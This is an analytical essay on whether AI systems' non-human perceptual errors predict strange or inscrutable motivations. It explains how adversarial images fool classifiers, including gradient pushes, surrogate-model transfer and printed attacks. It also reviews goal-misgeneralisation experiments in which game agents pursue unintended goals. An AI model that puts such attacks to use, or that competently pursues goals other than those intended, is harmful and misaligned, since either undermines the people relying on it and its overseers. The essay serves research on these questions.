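# Do Strange Perceptual Errors in AI Systems Predict Strange Motivations?

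## The claim to be judged and the terms it uses

AI systems that recognise images sometimes make mistakes that no person would make. Several writers treat these mistakes as evidence about what a future general AI, meaning a system that can do most kinds of work people do, would want. They reason that a machine that perceives things so differently from people will probably have goals that people would find bizarre or could not understand at all.

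Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, choosing the direction of each change to increase the classifier's error. The picture looked the same to the human eye, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

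Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, meaning an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and it persists after more than a decade of progress. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy subtly altered images and got GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe something else, with success rates of up to 97%.

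### Networks, representations and training

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, weights them, combines them and passes a new number on. During training, the network produces a guess, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights so that the next guess is slightly better. Nobody writes down the rule by which the network tells a panda from a gibbon. In Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (2015), David Berreby likens this to ordering in a restaurant, where the customer names the dish and leaves the method to the kitchen.

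Before giving an answer, the network's layers turn a picture into a long list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the picture. The network treats two pictures similarly when their lists are close together. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as single units, which suggests that the meaning lies in the whole space of such lists. In the panda case, that space differs sharply from human judgement, because the network puts two pictures that a person cannot tell apart into different classes.

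Two stages in training the models behind chatbots matter here. In pretraining, a model learns to predict parts of a large body of mostly human-made data, such as the next word of a web page. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a person or a program scores the action, and the training algorithm makes better-scoring actions more likely. Roughly, a model acquires most of its categories in pretraining, while reinforcement learning gives developers more direct control over what it tries to do.

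"Motivation" here means a lasting disposition, shown across different situations, to bring about or avoid something. The term does not imply feelings. GoogLeNet has no motivation in this sense because it only labels pictures. Anyone who draws conclusions about a general AI's goals from the panda error therefore needs to explain why evidence from a system without goals applies to a system with them.

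### The inference in four steps

Its defenders seldom set the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction runs as follows.

1. AI systems make non-human errors, that is, errors that people given the same input under comparable conditions would not make.
2. These errors arise because the systems have learned representations that differ from human ones, even where machines and people agree on almost all ordinary inputs.
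3. Whatever separates machine perception from human perception will also separate machine motivation from human motivation.
4. A general AI will therefore probably have motivations that are strange, inscrutable or both.

Premise 1 is a matter for experiment. Premise 2 has some early support. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same alteration could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. This matters because an error peculiar to one network would be poor evidence about AI in general. The theoretical paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also concerns a whole family of image networks. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. They compared what the classifiers had learned to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on natural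 pictures but fails on unusual ones.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A difference in perception might bear on motivation in at least three ways, and each requires different evidence.

In the shared-cause route, the proposed cause is training. Many learned rules can fit the same training data equally well but differ outside it, which is called underspecification. If perception and goals both come from such training, both remain undetermined in situations the data did not cover. Mistaking a panda for a gibbon matters here because it reveals a gap in what training settled, and similar gaps may exist in the goals. Fixing the classifier would then leave the goals unchanged, and the goals might be harder to fix. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on such images. They could do this because they knew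 the correct answer for each one, which was the same as for the original image. Developers may have no comparable answers for what a system should want in a situation unlike anything in training.

The content route is more direct. A goal has to be framed in some set of categories, and if the categories are odd, the goal may be odd too. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what a person values, or even can value, depends on the concepts that person is using. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) concludes that humans and machines must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values. Nautilus reports on a network that labelled a meaningless pattern "cheetah" with 99.6% confidence. Suppose a conservation system's goal were to increase the number of things this network labels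 "cheetah". The system could then meet its goal by printing the pattern. On this route the particular error does matter, because it indicates what the strange goal would be. This route also requires more than the shared-cause route, because the goal has to use the faulty category.

In the legibility route, the people watching an AI may be unable to work out what it is after because it frames its goals in categories they lack. Rane and colleagues give the example of a person who stands in a bike lane without knowing what one is. An observer who assumes everybody knows about bike lanes could conclude that this person is trying to get hit by a bicycle.

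They also put a limit on how bad such a misreading can be. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behaviour and works backwards to the rewards behind it. Let T stand for how the world really responds to actions and T̃ for the simplified picture on which the actor plans. One algorithm allows for T̃, while another assumes that the actor knows T. The difference between the two resulting policies, in the value they achieve on the true task, is at most

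γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where |R|max is the largest possible reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the future counts, and the last term measures the largest mismatch between the two pictures. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. For an actor who plans far ahead, then, a small difference in concepts leaves room for a very large error about values.

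People seem to handle the problem well, at least in easy cases. Rane and colleagues simulated walkers in a maze with two goals, where some walkers did not realise that they could pass through certain gaps. An algorithm that assumed every walker knew about the gaps inferred, confidently and wrongly, that these walkers preferred the goal they knew how to reach. A second algorithm, which estimated concepts and preferences together, got the preference right, and the judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to its output. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that an unfamiliar way of seeing makes motives unreadable. The participants understood the gaps themselves and only had to decide whether the walker did, whereas the legibility route is about categories that the observer lacks.

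### Strange, inscrutable and harmful motivations

The conclusion in step 4 covers two properties, but discussions of it often shift to a third, harm. Any of the three can occur without the others.

A strange motivation is one whose object no ordinary person would care about for its own sake. For example, a household robot might take every opportunity to leave drawers open by exactly two centimetres. Anyone who had lived with the robot for a week could still predict what it would do, and the harm would be minor, such as bruises from bumping into the drawers.

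An inscrutable motivation is one that people cannot identify or predict, whether or not the goal is strange. For example, an assistant might seek its users' approval, which is a familiar goal. But if it behaves in every observed situation just like an assistant that wants to help them, nobody can tell which of the two motivations it has.

Harmful motivations need be neither. An AI agent that commits fraud to make money for its owner is pursuing something that every court understands.

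The routes support different conclusions. The content route predicts oddly framed goals, which would be strange but perhaps easy to identify once somebody had found the odd category. The legibility route predicts inscrutable goals. The shared-cause route, taken alone, supports only the prediction that a system's goals will differ from what its developers intended, and an unintended goal can be ordinary, such as getting a high score. Predicting harm from any of these routes requires a further argument about what the system can do and whom its goals would bring it into conflict with.

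### Who makes the inference, and in what form

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, presents an academic version of the legibility route in *Bounded Alignment* (2025). He argues from the agent's senses and body and does not use adversarial examples. How an agent perceives and acts determines its affordances, the possibilities for perception and action that its surroundings offer it. Minai argues that a general AI will differ greatly from people in its affordances and in the range of states it can be in. He concludes that the two will typically lack a common representational framework in which to agree on values, much as people and other animals lack one. He therefore sets a lower target for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human norms. "Bounded alignment" requires only that an agent's behaviour be acceptable almost always to almost everyone it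 affects.

The comparison with animals poses a problem for the inference. Minai accepts that people cannot know what it is like to be a bat, but he points out that they readily understand why a bee stings someone who swats at it, since people fight back too. He attributes this understanding to shared biology and to similar drives that evolution has given all animals. An artificial agent would lack both, so he expects it to be "far more inscrutable". But on this explanation, shared drives let people understand a bee even though it perceives the world very differently. An AI would then be hard to understand mainly because it lacks those drives, and its unusual perception would contribute relatively little. Minai also thinks that designers can reduce the problem by building agents more like biological ones. He leaves open whether agents much more intelligent than humans would be benevolent.

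David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argues on the discussion forum LessWrong that adversarial inputs are a main piece of evidence that AI systems have "alien concepts". Even when the systems otherwise seem to grasp a concept well, they respond to features of the data that people find incoherent or cannot perceive, and people generally cannot predict how they will misbehave on adversarial inputs. He concludes that an AI's good performance is a weaker reason for trust than a person's. When a person passes the bar exam, observers can infer a good deal about that person's competence, because they know what usually goes with such a performance in humans. They can infer less when an AI passes. Krueger thinks signs of good character are also weaker evidence in an AI, and weaker still because developers train AI systems to win human approval. This is a modest use of the legibility route,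 since it does not require the system's goals to be strange.

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In 2015 Berreby observed in Nautilus that people can understand why somebody sees the face of Jesus in toast, because they share the same perceptual system, but that they can't understand a neural network's errors in this way. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), warned against assuming that AI generalises from human principles as people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect advanced AI to acquire goals that nobody chose, and they cite the odd behaviour of current chatbots as part of their evidence.

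Opponents dispute two parts of the argument. Some doubt that the errors are as foreign as they look. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the alterations computed from several networks reveals shapes that people can recognise, in one case a frog, though it does not rule out other causes of the errors. If this explanation is right, the networks may be reacting to faint versions of signals that people also use. A reader of Krueger's post raised a related doubt, asking whether the failures come from alien concepts or merely from a different sensory apparatus, which would be easier to fix and less likely to lead to misbehaviour. Krueger called this a good point and knew of no research on the question in that form. Other opponents accept that the errors are foreign but deny premise 3. A system may misread a doctored photograph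 and still use the word "panda" correctly everywhere else, including in whatever goals it has. Berreby himself acknowledged that an AI that calls a dog an ostrich is no threat.

### What would count as success

The inference succeeds if learning about non-human perceptual errors should raise someone's estimate that a general AI will have strange or inscrutable motivations. The errors must still look non-human after a fair comparison with human performance, and at least one of the routes must operate in systems that have goals. The errors must also be more likely in systems that will develop such motivations than in systems that won't. If a system with ordinary aims would mislabel the altered panda as often as a system with strange or inscrutable ones, the mislabelling is not evidence either way.

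Stronger claims need more evidence. Pachocki warns that people cannot assume AI systems generalise as humans do, and a single clear failure goes a long way towards establishing this. The panda case is nearly enough by itself. Step 4 is a prediction about what AI systems will want, and isolated errors cannot confirm it, because a motivation has to show across different situations. Suppose an office agent misreads one doctored email and deletes a file, which is a perceptual error. If the agent keeps finding ways to delete such files across different settings, when nobody has doctored anything, there is reason to credit it with a motivation.

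## Finding out whether a perceptual error is really non-human

A machine's mistake can look absurd because the person judging it had an easier task. Someone who reads about the panda can study the picture for as long as they like and give any answer, including that nothing has changed, whereas GoogLeNet had to pick one label from a fixed list. To establish that an error is non-human, researchers have to give people and machines the same input, the same viewing time and the same possible answers. They can then compare which items each gets wrong.

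### Equal conditions

People and language models often get different inputs from text that looks the same. A program called a tokeniser typically cuts the text into tokens, which are words or common fragments of words, and passes the model a number for each. "Strawberry" might arrive as one number for "straw" and another for "berry". If a user asks how often the letter r occurs in the word, a person can read the letters off the page, but the model can answer only if it has learned which letters go with each number. Chatbots became known for wrongly answering "two". This looks like a failure to count that no literate adult would share, but an adult given only the two numbers would also have to remember which letters each one stood for.

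One simple check is to type the word with a space between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If the model then counts the letters correctly, its mistake came from the format of the input and is poor evidence of an odd concept of number. If it still miscounts, the error is more likely to be non-human.

Pictures allow a closer match, but viewing time has to be controlled. The standard image networks of the 2010s, convolutional neural networks (CNNs), processed a picture in one pass through their layers, while a person can look again. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore showed people each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, which limits further processing in the brain. Their networks had learned 1,000 labels, including many breeds of dog, so the researchers also matched the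 answers by grouping the labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and truck, and having people choose from the same 16.

The pictures must also be hard enough to produce many errors. People and good networks both get about 96% of ordinary photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare. Researchers therefore use silhouettes, line drawings or distorted pictures, so most of their findings concern unusual inputs.

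### Comparing errors item by item

Two observers can be wrong equally often about entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how often two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They took the formula, known as Cohen's kappa, from research on agreement between human raters:

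κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share they would reach by chance if their errors were independent. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, it equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of 1 means the two observers err on exactly the same items, and a kappa of 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

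As an invented example, suppose a person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and a machine gets 70 right, as follows.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 | 17 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.63 + 0.13 = 0.76. Expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62. Kappa is therefore 0.14 / 0.38, or about 0.37. The two observers share 13 errors, compared with the six expected by chance.

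The 17 pictures that only the machine got wrong are the candidates for non-human errors, though other people might also have got some of them wrong. The seven pictures that only the person got wrong lower kappa too, even though the machine got them right, so a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of non-human errors. A machine that got all 100 right would have a kappa of exactly 0 with this person. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general and shows that any difference in accuracy puts a ceiling on kappa, which is 0.74 for accuracies of 80% and 70%.

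Kappa also doesn't depend on what the wrong answer was. If a person mistakes a dog for a cat and a machine mistakes the same dog for an oven, the two errors count as agreement. The panda case seems so odd because of the content of the error, which has to be analyzed separately.

Even with those limits, the 2020 results showed a large gap between people and networks on 1,280 pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, compared with 0.068 for people and ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Newer networks were no closer to people than AlexNet, a 2012 network that scored 0.080. Yet the networks agreed closely with one another, with a kappa as high as 0.793 between two of different design. The gap between people and networks was smaller on silhouettes. These results supported the first premise of the inference, that AI systems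 make non-human errors, and suggested that a whole class of systems shared such errors.

Klein and colleagues later checked how reliable such findings were. Earlier studies had often reported kappa without error bars, and with 400 trials the 95% interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. They advise at least 1,000 trials per observer. When they reanalysed a 2021 comparison of people with 52 networks on distorted photographs, they still found that people were more consistent with one another than networks were with people, but many of the differences between networks did not hold up. Accuracy may also explain part of the gap between people and machines, because two people tended to be closer in accuracy than a person and a machine, which allows a higher kappa.

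### How an invisible change alters a label

Kappa measures how much two systems' errors occur on the same inputs. To learn about a network's representations from an error, researchers also need to know how the error arises. They have studied this most closely in adversarial examples.

To change a network's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon", an attacker uses the gradient, which describes how the network's output responds to small changes in the numbers that make up the picture. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number slightly would favour the gibbon label, and the attacker moves every number a tiny step in that direction. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes this as giving the picture a little push.

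Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so small a push can have so large an effect. On their account, networks respond to small changes in a roughly linear way, so that the effects of many separate changes simply add up. Suppose a classifier computes the gibbon score minus the panda score as a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight, and the average size of a weight is m, the difference in scores rises by

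ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n is 150,528. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. With an average weight of 0.01, a made-up figure, changing every value by one step raises the gibbon score relative to the panda score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If these are the only two labels and the panda score starts 2 points ahead, the classifier goes from 88% confident of a panda to 98% confident of a gibbon.

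Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect, because increases and decreases would mostly cancel and the total would grow only with the square root of n. If all the weights are equal in size, the typical change is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the calculated one. This is why a grainy photograph usually keeps its label, even though an equally faint calculated change can overturn it.

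This account weakens the link between adversarial errors and odd concepts. A scorer with sensible weights would also be vulnerable if it added up enough small contributions. However, real networks are only approximately linear, and the explanation has not led to a fix. OpenAI noted that hiding the gradient does not help, because an attacker can train a copy of the network and use the copy's gradient instead. Pictures that fool the copy very often fool the original. The effect can also persist outside the computer. Researchers printed altered pictures on plain paper and photographed them with a phone, and a classifier still labeled a washer as a safe.

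Linearity does not explain which patterns the attacker pushes towards. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether those patterns carry real information. They altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network entirely on images made this way and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

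The new network reached useful accuracy on the normal photographs, which it could not have done if the alterations had been meaningless noise. The faint patterns added to the dog pictures must therefore also occur in genuine pictures of cats, where they help to predict the label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, conclude that a fooled classifier responds consistently to features that people cannot see, and so responds reasonably by an "alien reasoning process".

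This supports the second premise, that non-human errors come from non-human representations, better than the panda case alone does. It also fits the linear account, since a network can add up thousands of faint, slightly informative contributions. But a pattern that predicts labels in one collection of photographs may reflect how people gathered and prepared that collection, and may not be a feature of cats in other photographs.

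### Texture and shape

The features in that experiment were invisible to people, but there are others that people see and give little weight. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They had people and networks classify the object in each image, and told the people that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

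The networks seem to rely on texture largely because their training data did not require them to use shape. In ImageNet, the photo collection they were trained on, texture is often enough to identify the object. A network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary test photographs. When the researchers replaced the texture of every training photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, a network of the same design chose shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the way human sight develops also shifts networks towards shape.

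Later work has made the original contrast look less clear. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out three problems with the test.

- The "texture" in the mixed pictures often included pieces of outline and colour. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further examples of such leaks.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it a larger share of the picture.
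- People answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background of the test pictures raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on painted textures did. The score therefore depends on the test pictures as well as on the network.

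Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy observers keep when one kind of information is missing, instead of forcing two kinds into conflict. They tested twenty people and a range of networks on photographs with the texture smoothed away, the colour removed, or the picture cut into squares and shuffled. People chose from written category names instead of icons. An older type of ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, so it did not depend heavily on texture. It lost much more when the researchers disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of parts, by shuffling a grid of 6 by 6 squares. It then kept only 28% of its accuracy, while people kept 76%.

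Newer training closed about three quarters of that gap while still using neural networks. ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and the more recent ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. Some other networks still depended heavily on local shape, and the models closest to people were those that had learned from pictures together with text. The choice of photographs may have affected the comparison, because the researchers selected most of them for the especially high confidence of a ResNet-50. Still, the older network differed from people in a better test, though not in the way textbooks describe.

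### Where the measures stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent models often see better than the people they are compared with, which changes what the comparison is about. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, suspected that models trained on huge collections of web images had already met blur and noise in training. They therefore designed six unusual distortions, such as replacing the tiles of a picture with small pictures of similar colour, or cutting it into bent vertical strips. In the laboratory, 19 people completed 11,400 trials. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and did far better on the other three. Kappa between people and models still ranged only from 0 to about 0.4.

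The researchers conclude that the models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like. That is plausible, but the low kappa values make the errors look more foreign than they are. Where a model far outperforms people, the difference in accuracy keeps kappa low, and many of the disagreements are human errors that the model avoided. Success by unfamiliar means may still matter to the inference because it also suggests unfamiliar representations, although the argument began with strange errors.

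Some of the newest models do err on the same silhouettes as people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, and four of those matched or exceeded the average kappa between two people, 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, at 0.589. The study also tested simpler judgements. In one task, models picked which of three coloured marks was least like the others, and the study scored their answers against human choices. In another, they counted the groups of same-coloured points in a scatterplot. Many of the models were vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text.

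| | Silhouettes right | Kappa with people | Odd colour as people chose | Colour groups counted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
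| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.436 | 31.9% | 47.5% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did no better on the odd-colour task than a model that always named the same position, which would have scored 35%. The model whose silhouette errors were most like people's was mediocre at matching their colour judgements and poor at counting colours, so being human-like on one visual task is weak evidence of being human-like on another. Later releases are not reliably closer to people either, since Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower kappa than Opus 4.6. Such differences may be partly noise, because there were only 80 silhouettes and Klein and colleagues advise 1,000 trials.

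The counting task may contain the best candidates for non-human errors in current models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong number for all 40 scatterplots, at least one of which had only two colours. Athreya and Malladi had no human answers to these plots, only a published estimate that people can handle roughly six to twelve colours, but an attentive adult seems very unlikely to miscount two. However, the scoring program took the first number in each reply, so a model could also have lost points because of how it formatted its answer.

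In the smaller open models, the parts that process the image carried more information about grouping than the written answers did. An error may therefore arise between processing the image and writing the answer, in which case it would be weak evidence of a strange visual representation.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when current models list the objects in a picture, a model that misses or invents an object on one attempt often repeats the mistake on another. On computer screens, asking a model to review its own draft helped little, because it confirmed true and false items at nearly the same rate. More reasoning did not always help either. On 20 screens, GPT-6.1's default setting added 16.3 false items per screen and did not reduce the number it missed. A second model was a better check, since it shared only part of the first one's tendency to err. Because these errors persist,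 they are better evidence about the model than random slips would be. But if two models share only some of their errors, the rest are weaker evidence about AI systems in general than the near-uniform errors of the 2020 networks seemed to be.

Some of the recurring mistakes are ones a person might make at a glance. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which covers a decade of models that describe pictures, describes an older system that mistook a doorway for a mirror and a Gemini model that mistook a lamp for a second gun. Recognition errors became less frequent over the decade, and all the models did well on a standard set of everyday photographs.

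### What adversarial pictures do to people

Adversarial examples seem to be the clearest remaining case of a non-human error, because people notice nothing wrong with the altered panda. But an alteration that people don't notice could still affect which label they choose. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) found that pictures altered to fool machines also biased people who had little time to look. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) found that very faint alterations also biased people.

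Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, described one version of the experiment in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023). People saw two pictures side by side, neither of which showed a cat, and had to say which looked more like one. The researchers had altered one picture so that computer vision systems would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. When the researchers changed no pixel value by more than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, people's choices still shifted from chance by about 2 to 3% toward the picture altered to be classified as a cat. Larger alterations had a stronger effect.

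Both pictures carried an alteration of the same strength, so people can't have been reacting merely to a slight graininess. Something in the cat-directed change looked a little more like a cat to them, which fits the earlier finding that averaged alterations can contain shapes people recognise. The researchers had designed the changes to fool several networks at once and to keep working when the geometry of the picture shifted. Such changes probably rely on more widely shared features than an attack on a single network would, so the result may not carry over to the original panda.

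The effect is also much smaller in people. An alteration of this kind can make a classifier nearly certain of the wrong label, but it only slightly shifts people's choices when they have to pick between two poor options. There is no sign that people make the same confident mistake, so the panda error still counts as non-human. But because people share some of the sensitivity, it no longer follows that the network must be responding to something with no counterpart in human vision.

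### Uneven abilities and unknown goals

Even a clearly non-human error has to be explained before we can infer anything from it about motivation. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer an explanation that competes with the idea of an alien mind that wants alien things. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are countless kinds of goals and environments, they argue, no single scale can rank all intelligent systems. They use the term "strange intelligence" for a profile of strengths and weaknesses unlike the typical human one. A system with such a profile may outperform people at one task and fail at another that they find trivial, sometimes within the same field.

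Odd errors are then to be expected from a system that reaches human-like results by another method. The philosophers compare this to flight, which evolved separately in different groups of animals and works differently in each. People have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. One bizarre mistake therefore should not count against a system's overall ability, nor should one excellent test score be treated as proof of it.

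The same caution applies to goals, perhaps more strongly. This definition measures intelligence by how well a system achieves its goals, and two systems with the same profile of abilities could pursue different goals. OpenAI mentions a program trained to play the video game Pong. By changing the picture in ways too faint for a person to see, researchers could make the program move its paddle down when it should have moved it up. The attack didn't change the trained program itself, so it made the program play badly without giving it a new goal.

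Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be hard to understand. They say that people struggle even to grasp an octopus's goals, and that AI is stranger still. But their reasons are much the same as Minai's, and would be just as strong if classifiers never made perceptual errors such as misreading a panda. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also describe an AI's goals as imposed by its makers. If the makers succeed in imposing the goals they intend, those goals could be quite ordinary. The shared-cause route casts doubt on whether they succeed, and the strange-intelligence account does not try to settle the question. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) likewise notes that "alienness" can refer to several different properties. For instance, saying that an intelligence might organise its knowledge through unfamiliar distinctions is different from saying that its goals are alien.

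If anything, an uneven profile makes strange behaviour harder to read as a sign of strange motives. Suppose a kitchen robot keeps leaving the strawberries out of a dessert. It might dislike them, or it might mistake them for something that does not belong in food. An observer who knows that the robot's vision fails in odd places has to take the second explanation seriously, and could test it by labelling the bowl of strawberries. The error would bear on the robot's goals only if training had tied those goals to the faulty category, as has happened with some agents that learned to follow an object's colour instead of its shape.

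## How a non-human feature can enter a learned goal

A perceptual quirk becomes part of a learned goal only if it affects training while that goal is forming. The attack on the Pong program came after training, so it could not have shaped the program's goal. Small game-playing agents show how a quirk can enter a goal by the shared-cause route, where the reward leaves open what the agent should pursue. Experiments in which simple programs learned human ratings of actions give some support to the content route, where a goal is odd because the categories that define it are odd.

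### When two cues always coincide

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever it drops rubbish into a red, round bin. Every training room contains one such bin and nothing else red or round. A robot that has learned to look for red things earns as many points as one that has learned to look for round things, so training on those points does not favour either rule. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when somebody puts the robot in a room with a red square box and a blue round one. The robot may well go to one of them, but the reward did not determine which.

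Training can leave a goal underspecified. Suppose the designers intend a reward R, and a rival reward R′ agrees with R in every training situation. Behaviour that maximises one in training then also maximises the other. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent competently pursues R′ in a new situation where the two differ. For example, a robot that steers around the furniture in a new room to reach the wrong box has kept its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. A robot that just spins in circles has lost those skills, so its failure is not goal misgeneralisation.

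Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned points only by reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

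An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with that of an agent that ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin for comparison and found that their agent missed the real coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Their agent may therefore still have been slightly drawn to the coin.

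To test whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it was heading right. But the agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the learning of actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same agent had therefore learned two different stand-ins for the coin, the rightward direction in its actions and the wall in its critic, and anyone who used the critic to infer the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

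The researchers also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from lost competence. They compare how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent reacts in a fixed way to whatever it is facing. In a simple grid, they constructed paths to imitate each kind of failure. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that the wrong-goal path was goal-directed, and a probability of about 0.07 for the lost-competence path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so they had to judge the video-game agents by watching them.

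"Move right" is an unintended goal, but it is easy to understand and owes little to odd perception. Another of their games bears more directly on the inference. The agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held. A person who understood the display would not do this. The agent had learned to pursue keys, and it apparently treated the icons as keys too.

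### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line. This choice is not especially strange, since a person who had earned money for finding yellow lines might also be unsure which to choose. The researchers call the result misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the designers wanted lines.

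Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The agent received a shrunken copy of the picture, in which the red line disappeared about half the time and the yellow gem about a fifth of the time, so when the agent seemed to pass over the line, it often could not see it. They redrew both objects in pure colours and made the maze small enough to keep them visible, but the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

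They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and, in this study, also the particular mazes it trains on. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. The preference for the green line is puzzling to a human observer, because a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

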